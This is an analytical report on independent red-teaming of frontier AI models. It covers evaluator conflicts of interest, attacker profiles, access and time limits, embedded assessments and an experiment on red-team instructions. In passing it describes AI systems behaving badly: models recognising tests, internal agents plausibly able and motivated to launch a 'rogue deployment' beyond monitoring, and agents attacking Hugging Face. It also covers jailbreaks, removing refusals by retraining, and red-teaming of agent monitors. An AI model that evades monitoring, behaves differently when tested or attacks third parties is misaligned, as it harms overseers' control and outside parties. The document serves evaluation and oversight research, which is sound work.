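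Developers also choose their evaluators and often pay them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and if one agency did not give a top rating, the bank could go to another. An evaluator that wants repeat business has a similar reason to be lenient.

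The comparison with credit ratings only partly fits red-teaming. A bank needed a rating to sell a security, but developers do not currently need a certificate from an evaluator to release a model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with conflicting findings from outside groups in its system card. If a law made release depend on a pass, developers would have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Kalkar and Chowdhury work for Humane Intelligence, so they have a stake in how this market develops, although their argument does not depend on it.

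Evaluations may be biased toward alarming findings as well as lenient ones. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers have used somewhat alarming findings about capabilities to their advantage by choosing who gets access and what to feature in system cards. Customers can also take an alarming result on hacking ability as a sign that the model is powerful. A failed safeguard has no such appeal, so the pressure to soften findings is probably greatest in tests where people try to get past the safeguards.

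An evaluator may have other business with a developer that is worth more than its fee. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company as "embedded" evaluators. Their work will include testing safeguards, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. Accenture already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore put that arrangement at risk as well as the evaluation fee. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, has said that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are only useful if people trust them.

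Evaluators who take no money from developers still depend on them for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time, and a developer can offer less next time. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies.

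Developers can influence an evaluation most directly by controlling the published text. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with negotiations over embedded evaluation, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, 2026. Both companies had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence the month before. They worried that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators.

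The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but they matter more here because the facts that make a model risky can also be trade secrets.

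A developer can influence an outside report without paying for it or having a veto, as one case shows. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR took no payment. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report, and the two groups changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that their judgement calls in drafting and redacting were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. This was an incident investigation, not a red-team evaluation, but a red team that hopes to test a developer's next model has the same reason for caution.

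Contact between a developer's employees and outside evaluators can also cause problems. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators may hear less about faults that OpenAI's staff already know about.

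### Scarce expertise and refused payments

One reply to these worries is that complete separation from the companies would leave few people able to do the tests. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, pointed out that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers. The same is true in nuclear safety, where he has also worked. This shortage is a good reason to tolerate some past ties, but it doesn't excuse failing to disclose them, and it has little bearing on a current commercial contract.

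Some evaluators, such as METR, accept no compensation for their risk assessments. METR's account of its funding says that it also cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept significant amounts of free tokens, which it would otherwise have to buy to use the companies' models. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

Refusing the companies' money is expensive. METR's founder explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that the group has to compete with AI companies for people who understand the latest safety research. Donors have so far made this possible. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Few other evaluators could raise that much, and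 those that do may depend on the few large donors who recur in the mapping of system cards.

The third reply is that evaluators' contracts can protect their right to publish, but the evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI described real protections for some evaluators in statements to Reuters, but the contract that Reuters saw lets developers withhold consent over confidential material. How much protection that leaves depends on who decides what is confidential.

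Under several proposals, companies would still pay for evaluations but would no longer choose the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field. Under a more detailed plan from Kalkar and colleagues, a fund administrator would collect mandatory fees, assign evaluators and pay them for completing stages of work, whatever they conclude. Evaluators could not sell repair or advisory services to companies they assess, a rule modelled on US restrictions on financial auditors.

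The details of a funding pool matter because pooling alone does not guarantee independence. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still needs more money from Meta. Anthropic has said that funding for embedded evaluators should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, but that it is paying Accenture directly for now because the work is urgent.

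### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

Evaluators have also tried to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. SecureBio aims to follow it. The first version was updated on December 4, 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the standard covers access to the model, contingent compensation and recusal.

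Contingent compensation is pay that depends on the result, such as a bonus if the model passes. Banning it removes the most direct incentive, but an evaluator on a flat fee may still hope for another contract. The recusal rule bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold its shares. This rule is clear and easy to check, but it would not cover the friendships and shared offices that METR described. Readers learn about those only if the evaluator discloses them.

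AEF-1 therefore also includes a list of questions about the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest. Several organisations publish their answers. SecureBio's answers for GPT-6 Astra, which NPR quotes, let readers see that the test was rushed. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work.

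A voluntary standard for evaluators does not bind developers, so an evaluator that insists on every condition may lose the work to one that doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require third-party evaluations. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. In September 2026, evaluators published a further set of minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed. The conditions include independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. If most evaluators refused to work without these, a developer would find it harder to replace an evaluator that insisted on them.

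### How much "externally tested" tells a reader

Readers learn very little about evaluators who are not named. OpenAI's reference to "expert humans and external testers" for GPT-5.6 could cover independent organisations, contractors working to OpenAI's instructions, or both. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the testers' skill or funding, or whether they agree with OpenAI's summary. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting evaluations, lists six types of information that a report should include, among them the auditor's identity and the integrity of the process. Individual experts may have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially if they work on weapons, but a developer can still state whether it paid them.

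Naming the evaluator lets readers look for its own account of the work and its record with other developers. It also puts the evaluator's reputation at stake, and METR or Irregular could object publicly if a system card misrepresented its work, as far as its contract allowed. But the name alone doesn't show which of the Frontier Model Forum's three jobs the evaluator did. METR would be an external assessor whether it reviewed a developer's report or attacked the developer's safeguards.

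Payment is a reason to examine a result more closely, but not to dismiss it. A paid evaluator that chose its own methods and published a full report gives readers more evidence to assess than an unpaid one mentioned in a single sentence of the developer's card. Payment is more worrying when the developer also chose the evaluator and approved the text, because readers may then be unable to tell whether the finding was favourable or an unfavourable one was suppressed. A wider business relationship, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, is more troubling than a fee for one evaluation.

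Government testers have the fewest commercial reasons to please a developer and may know about threats that nobody else in the process knows about. But they often rely on developers for early access, and governments have interests of their own, including good relations with companies they want to attract. Their work can also be hard for outsiders to see, as with the US government's testing of Gemini 4 Carbon. The UK institute wrote that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. A statement that a government tested a model is good evidence that someone outside the company examined it, but it doesn't show whether the model passed.

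## Which attackers and users do red teams stand in for?

A threat model determines much of what a red-team evaluation can reveal, because it defines which tasks the testers try and which results count as dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Developers are often vague about who or what poses the risk.

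*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes two hypothetical attackers who would both fit the label "moderately capable". One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, has less than $1,000 and access to a shared university laboratory, and has pursued a plan for months. The other is a criminal group of five with better technical skills, at least $50,000 and no more than a week. The graduate already knows the biology, so testing whether the model can recall facts about pathogens would reveal little about how much it would help. A better test would have people with PhD-level knowledge try to use the model for planning. A recall test is more useful for the criminals, who lack knowledge of their targets. So a model could pass the test designed for one attacker and still be a great help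 to the other.

### How developers describe the attackers they worry about

Zhang searched twelve developers' safety frameworks, as they stood in April 2026, for every description of someone who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The coding company Magic gave one of the most specific descriptions, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack. Other developers used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" with little explanation. Anthropic described several kinds of weapons-maker but no cyber attacker. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't describe an attacker in either area.

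These gaps can change a result. Zhang asks, for example, whether a test should allow five attempts at a task or a hundred. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and about an 87% chance in a hundred. The right number depends on the attacker's patience and budget, so a developer that has not specified these has no principled way to choose.

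In its framework, OpenAI aims to match the upper end of the effort it expects from attackers. Outsiders can't check whether a test does this unless OpenAI states how much skill, money and time it expects attackers to have. A developer may give its testers a more detailed attacker profile than its framework contains. But if developers don't publish these profiles, two companies can seem to measure the same risk while testing for quite different attackers.

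### Six attributes of an attacker

As a remedy, Zhang proposes a taxonomy with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. It is meant mainly for developers of open-weight models, whose weights (their learned numbers) anyone can download.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products | Makes breakthroughs in AI | A standard vocabulary for sharing information on cyber threats |
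| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Research on how people acquire skills and unwritten know-how |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a very small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | A model of terrorist groups, applied to 254 cases |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, purpose-built facilities | A framework for analysing computer intrusions |
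| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | The cost of real attacks, including 40 terrorist plots in Europe |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Six months or more | Records of terrorist planning and of network intrusions |

To build the taxonomy, Zhang asked which capacities would help someone cause harm with an AI system, and looked for themes that recurred in four earlier works on cyberattacks, biological risk and weapons of mass destruction. Zhang then divided each of the six attributes into tiers, using existing theories for four of them and data for the other two, money and time. The taxonomy leaves out motive because it covers only what attackers are able to do.

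Some of the evidence is thin. Only 272 of 1,360 terrorism cases had usable information on timing. The terrorism figures measure planning time before an attack, while the cyber figures leave out preparation and measure how long intruders stayed in a network before someone noticed, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both as rough guides. The top financial tier also rests on very few cases, such as the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which cost about $69 million in today's money.

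Two evaluators could also easily place the same attacker in different tiers. Even Zhang's own placement of the invented criminal group is odd, because the group rents its infrastructure and the tier is defined by owning and controlling it. Zhang checked the taxonomy against a published list of quality criteria, but this was a self-assessment, and a trial by several independent evaluators would be a stronger test.

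Even a rough profile would help if a developer had to commit to it before seeing the results, because the developer could not then dismiss a bad result by deciding that the successful attacker had been unrealistically skilled. Zhang proposes that developers use all six attributes to describe their expected attackers in their frameworks, and explain in each system card how the tests took account of them. An outside body would check this and keep a public register of the profiles, each dated before the results were known. Economists register trials in a similar way.

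### Which attacker does a test imitate?

The next table groups Zhang's tiers into four broad types of attacker. The figures for the skilled individual come from a RAND study on protecting model weights, which Zhang summarises. The grouping and the column on persistence are interpretations, and real attackers will often fall between the rows.

| Attacker | Skill | Money | Time | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
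| Curious novice | Can use a chatbot, knows little of the subject | Under $1,000 | Hours | Gives up after some refusals, or copies a published jailbreak |
| Skilled individual | Proficient in one relevant field | Up to $10,000 | A few weeks | Changes approach after each failure |
| Funded group | Several specialists | $50,000 to $10 million | Weeks to months | Shares out the work and recovers from setbacks |
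| State | Leading experts in most fields | Over $10 million | Six months or more | Runs several efforts at once and keeps what it learns |

A few hours of expert testing doesn't match any of these rows. The tester knows at least as much as a skilled individual but has only as much time as the novice. Zhang adds that people spend the start of a session getting used to the test environment, which leaves even less time for the attack. If an expert gets past the safeguards in an afternoon, a similar person with three weeks almost certainly could too. If the expert fails, the developer learns something about attackers who give up quickly but very little about those in the other three rows.

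An open competition, such as the DEF CON event or Gray Swan's contests, is more like the early days after a public release, when many curious people and a few very skilled ones try a model at once. It produces a wide variety of attacks, but it represents a funded group poorly, because contestants competing for a prize have a reason to keep their methods to themselves and few of them are likely to know much about weapons.

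Automated attacks can come closer to matching a funded group's budget. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours for automated attacks on GPT-5.6, far more than a lone attacker could afford, but a program that searches for jailbreaks does not plan an operation or recruit specialists. Budget also affects tests of what models can do. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models completed more cyber tasks when allowed to generate more text, so low-budget tests had underestimated what a well-funded attacker could get from the models.

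States are the hardest attackers to imitate, because few testers outside government know how state weapons programmes work. In February 2026, Anthropic said that even after extensive evaluations it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It would have been much easier to rule out such help for novices using the same tests.

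The rows also overlap, because once a skilled person publishes a method that works, a novice can use it without understanding it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes how people began sharing jailbreaks on social media and the code-hosting site GitHub within months of ChatGPT's release. A test with novices alone therefore underestimates what novices will be able to do later.

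### Why released weights change the attacker

Someone who attacks a hosted model such as GPT-6.2 Astra has to get past the model's refusals and the developer's filters and monitoring. The developer can notice the attempts, close the account and fix the fault. The developer can do none of this once an attacker has downloaded a model's weights. The attacker can then run the model privately without filters, try as often as the hardware allows, and retrain the model to remove its refusals.

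When a model's weights are open, the ability to retrain it matters more than the ability to persuade it through a chat window. Retraining belongs to the fourth of Zhang's five tiers of technical sophistication, but open-weight developers need to worry about more than experts. An expert has to spend the skill and money only once, then can put the altered model online, giving anyone able to run it a version without refusals.

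A developer cannot recall released weights, so attackers can return to them years later with better methods. A test before release therefore has to allow for attackers more capable than any who exist at the time. Finding faults after release also helps the developer less. One policy expert whom Singh and colleagues interviewed thought red-teaming was probably most valuable before deployment, and pointed out that a developer can't remove a dangerous capability from a model whose weights are already public.

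A realistic red team for an open-weight model would include people who retrain it. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to Zhang, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological know-how. Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published descriptions of the attackers they expect, although they have the least control over their models after release.

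### Who the testers are

Developers say more about how they choose testers than about who the testers were. In OpenAI's 2024 white paper, Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI starts with threat modelling and uses it to decide whom to recruit. The ideal group may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. OpenAI also gave knowledge of a region's politics as an example of useful expertise. The range of voices and accents among GPT-4o's testers helped OpenAI build evaluations of how the model performed for different speakers.

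Those were selection criteria in 2024, not a breakdown of the people selected. OpenAI's more recent descriptions emphasise expertise. For GPT-5.6, it used the phrase "expert humans and external testers", which doesn't specify the testers' countries or the languages they worked in.

Interview studies give a partial picture of the wider field. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) covers 22 practitioners in eight countries. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The researchers also traced 107 red-teaming datasets and code repositories. Universities produced 39 alone and 34 with companies, companies produced 19 alone, and open-source communities produced 15. *Organization Matters* is based on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, more than half of whom had less than a year of experience with it.

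These samples are small and probably skewed. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited to the first study agreed to take part, so its findings may apply more to academic red-teaming than to the teams behind system cards. Still, if developers reuse attacks written mostly by computer scientists, later tests will have their writers' blind spots.

Language is a clearer gap. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) links the dominance of English in red-teaming to differences in safety between languages. Researchers have tried training models on translated attacks, or telling a model to "think in English". Both methods may help with harms that are much the same everywhere, but they are less likely to help with a false rumour or an insult that exists in only one country, because it has no English original.

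A combined success rate can hide a model's weakness in one language. If a campaign made 900 attempts in English, of which 18 succeeded, and 100 in Korean, of which 20 succeeded, the overall attack success rate would be 3.8%. That is close to the English rate of 2%, but the Korean rate would be 20%. To compare languages fairly, a developer would need to test equivalent requests in each language, have fluent speakers score the answers, and publish the rates separately.

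### A test by people who know the stereotype

A Korean exercise shows what testers with local experience can contribute, and how the work can harm them. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term that implies their graduates are less able. An English-speaking red team would probably not think to test for this prejudice.

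The researchers advertised on two Korean online communities, and 117 people responded. They asked applicants about their experience of the stereotype and screened them for symptoms of trauma, excluding seven who showed signs of hyperarousal. Each session took place by video call, lasted two to two and a half hours and paid $38. After 20 minutes of training, participants spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce harmful stereotypes about *jibangdae*. They chose the chatbot, usually ChatGPT, and could consult a sheet of prompt templates.

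Participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 of them successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Many drew on their own lives. One tutor based a scenario on having heard that parents wanted tutors from prestigious universities. The most common problem, noted 35 times, was answers that assumed regional universities were inferior. Participants also objected to answers that treated discrimination as a fact of life for the individual to overcome. A filter that looks for insults would miss most answers of this kind.

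The 63% success rate is not a reliable measure of how biased the chatbots were. Participants scored their own attempts, and some admitted pushing the model so directly that they could not tell whether the model or their prompting was responsible for the answer. Kim and colleagues also had no comparison group of outsiders, so the study can't show that people from regional universities find more problems than others would. They do cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This is evidence that the two groups judge harm differently, which matters when developers decide what counts as a failure.

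Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task, and it rose by a large amount (the paper's effect size is about 1.1 standard deviations). Negative feelings rose by a similar amount. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One said that hearing the stereotype from an AI felt like hearing it from the whole world, because the system had learned from society.

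The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the hurtful content from that of a tiring task, though the interviews strongly suggest the content was responsible. The figures may understate the risk to other testers, since the researchers excluded the applicants most likely to suffer, offered a meditation break and told everyone they could stop at any time with full pay. Few commercial crowdwork tasks are likely to include such precautions. Ahmad and colleagues name psychological harm as a risk of red-teaming, especially for people from marginalised groups, and recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support.

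Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short. Many described finding purpose in protecting others like them, and some felt proud when an attack succeeded, even though the model's answer hurt. This makes it hard to conclude that developers should exclude affected people from red teaming to protect them, since they would still encounter the same answers later as users.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

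Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. The interviews they quote date from 2023, before most of today's testing arrangements existed, but the disagreements in them persist. Interviewees described three kinds of useful expertise: knowledge of AI systems, knowledge of a field such as medicine, and cultural knowledge from belonging to a group.

Interviewees disagreed about whether experts or members of the public deserve priority. One, called Zhì, complained that companies were using people picked "off the street" and asked why anyone should trust their findings. Grace, an expert in auditing algorithms, thought that specialists like her were often less representative than the public, because anyone can use a chatbot. For example, a community college student at DEF CON asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer,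 a weakness that a professional tester would have had no reason to look for.

The two sides are partly talking about different harms. Singh and colleagues use Feffer and colleagues' distinction between risks with an agreed definition, such as leaking private information, and risks with a disputed one, such as unfairness. The choice of testers makes little difference when a model leaks a password, but it partly decides the result when the model describes a group in a way that some readers find accurate and others demeaning. One security specialist, who described himself as hard to offend, doubted that any single set of limits could satisfy everyone.

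Public events give the public only partial control over this decision. Singh and colleagues point out that participants usually test systems that companies have already built and have little influence over systems still in development. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that more work was needed to include public views in decisions about how models should behave.

To find problems in ordinary use, testers should resemble the users. But a panel that exactly matched the public would include very few people from small groups. A group that makes up 0.5% of users would supply one tester in a panel of 200, so a developer that cares about harm to that group has to recruit more of its members than a proportional panel would include. Recruitment alone isn't enough. Singh and colleagues recount how crowdworkers at Anthropic repeated slight variations of one attack to finish faster. People behave this way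 when they are paid by the task, and a developer learns little about ordinary users from it.

Tests of safeguards against serious misuse need the strongest attackers the developer can reasonably expect, with enough time and money for the results to be convincing. It is little reassurance if a thousand typical users fail to get help with a weapon, because one capable person may be enough to cause the harm or publish the method. Measuring a model's dangerous abilities takes subject experts who can draw out its best work and recognise it, while trials with novices measure how much a beginner would gain.

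Some harms call for both kinds of tester. In the Korean case, people from regional universities could first identify the answers that demean them, and skilled attackers could then test how easily the model produces such answers and whether a fix withstands their attacks. This would also spare the first group from provoking the same insults for every new version of the model.

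## What access, time and instructions do testers get?

Even testers who closely resemble the expected attackers can find only what their access, time and instructions allow. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an outside tester's conditions into access to the model, information about it, and time, so that companies, evaluators and regulators can describe them in common terms. The proposal leaves out instructions, which a later experiment found can also change the results.

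### What each kind of access can reveal

The table runs from what any customer has to what only employees usually have.

| Access | Question it helps a tester answer |
|---|---|
| Public interface | Can a customer get harmful help from the product as sold? |
| Version without safeguards | What could the model do for someone who got past every safeguard? |
| Visible reasoning | Does a poor result reflect a lack of ability or something else, such as a refusal? |
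| Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own data) | What could someone get from the model by retraining it? |
| Weights and internal signals | Does the model have abilities or faults that prompts do not bring out? |
| Internal documents | Do the developer's own tests support its public claims? |
| Presence inside the company | Do the company's controls on its own AI agents work in daily use? |

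Charnock and colleagues group access to the model into three types. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning or a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives full access to the internals. Access still counts as black-box when the model has no trained refusals, its filters are off and its reasoning is visible, because the tester sees only what the model writes. "Black-box access" in a system card could therefore mean that testers had the same access as an ordinary customer or that they had a model with no safeguards.

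Testers who use the public interface are testing the real product, but its filters can hide what the model can do, and usage limits can prevent testers from making enough attempts for a reliable estimate. Testing a version without safeguards avoids the problem with filters. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that comparing versions with and without safeguards measures how well the safeguards work. If a model helps with 80 of 100 dangerous requests without safeguards and with 2 when they are on, the safeguards account for the difference.

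Access to a model's reasoning can change how a tester interprets a good result. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR and Apollo Research have had access to the reasoning of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5, it found little sign in the answers that the model was deliberately underperforming, but in 52% of samples the reasoning contained signs that the model had recognised a test.

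Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, and for hosted models that customers can retrain through the developer's service. Grey-box access can also make a short test more precise. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before selecting one. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of choosing the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question. A tester who sees only the answers may need hundreds of attempts to estimate that rate, while one who sees the probabilities can read it from a single attempt. Seeing the probabilities probably saves fewer attempts when answers are long, because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

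White-box access lets testers use a model's internal signals to search for attacks and to look for behaviour that ordinary prompts don't trigger. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this on a closed model. Testers don't need permission to do it when a model's weights are published. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports, and the three it produced without company involvement all cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish weights.

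Documents help testers interpret what they find. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. This is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings, as it may have. Similarly, a model that seems able to plan an experiment may have memorised a published plan. Developers can also share less than the full documents. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is useful but relies on OpenAI's word.

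Deeper access adds to developers' worries about trade secrets, because token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that keep the weights on their own servers.

Evaluators also need to protect their private test questions. When they run these questions on a developer's servers, the developer could record them and later train on them. Bucknall and colleagues give this risk as one reason why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI, which left out the most secret questions. Without good privacy protections, an evaluator may have to choose between using its best test and keeping it secret for future use.

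### How many days?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that is. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make it concrete:

- Access Level 1 includes black-box access to a version without safeguards, visible reasoning, the ability to switch filters on and off, and basic documents such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).
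- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, the filters' responses and detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests.
- Access Level 3 adds the model's internals, direct access to the filters, and full internal reports and transcripts.

They judge that Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. All three levels include at least 20 business days, which the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. This is their own reading of the Code, and they had only public information about what companies provide.

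Actual tests have often been much shorter. Outside evaluators had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra. It had 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra, but had the repaired versions for only the last six.

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious faults. These testers can run existing tests and try known attacks, but rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But longer access delays the release, and the developer may change the model before testing ends.

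Testers also need more time as safeguards get stronger. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's red team took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. If this trend continues, a two-day test that would have broken an older model could miss the vulnerabilities in a newer one.

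A 2025 test shows how testers who run out of time might dismiss vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit. The US institute, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and used that access to learn how the system was built. It later red-teamed the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities but at first believed that attackers could not exploit them. Further analysis showed that attackers could do so by combining them with another kind of attack, and the full attack worked about half the time.

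### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that tests through an outside interface cannot show how well a company controls the AI agents it uses internally. An evaluator on site can attack the monitoring software, ask staff what happens after an alert, and follow up on anything unexpected.

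METR's Frontier Risk Report, based on an exercise in February and March 2026, was a step towards this, although METR mostly examined models and evidence that companies shared with it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, including how they used those models internally. METR studied the models' abilities and alignment and the companies' monitoring. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Tests of public products could hardly have supported this conclusion, because it depends on internal models and how closely companies monitor them.

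METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which nonpublic evidence METR could disclose in the public report. The companies had no editorial control, according to METR's statements as reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Readers have to trust METR about any evidence a company withheld, which could include support for an unwelcome conclusion. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrow right to redact, and that evaluators state whether the redactions matter to their conclusions.

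In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic was already using to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack was also embedded, but it shows that working on site doesn't guarantee deep access. The evaluators had six days there and could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

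Charnock, Williams and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refused a request would have to tell them why. On-site evaluators may come across trade secrets by accident, so the proposal allows companies to supervise them and restrict whom they work for afterwards. But supervision could make employees less willing to speak openly, and conversations with staff are one of the main benefits of being on site.

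### An experiment on instructions

Testers with the same access and the same time can still get different results if they receive different instructions. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, researchers reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. They found 13 dimensions on which instructions varied:

- Four concern the text itself: how specific the risk is, how long the instructions are, and whether they include examples or definitions of harm.
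- Four concern the people and the target: the testers' expertise, their role, their incentives and the system they attack.
- Five concern the procedure: rules of conduct, how results are scored, the format for reporting, limits on time and other resources, and whether testers work at the same time.

One exercise simply asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

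The researchers then ran an experiment in which AI agents carried out the attacks. They took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and AISI had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of specificity, which made 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most specific also named instructions for making a particular poison.

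The attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, produced 100 attacks from each version and used them on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. An automated method refined the attacks after each response. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the final responses from 1 to 10, and 6 or more counted as a success. Technical failures left 20,812 usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
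|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |
| Specificity of the risk | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |

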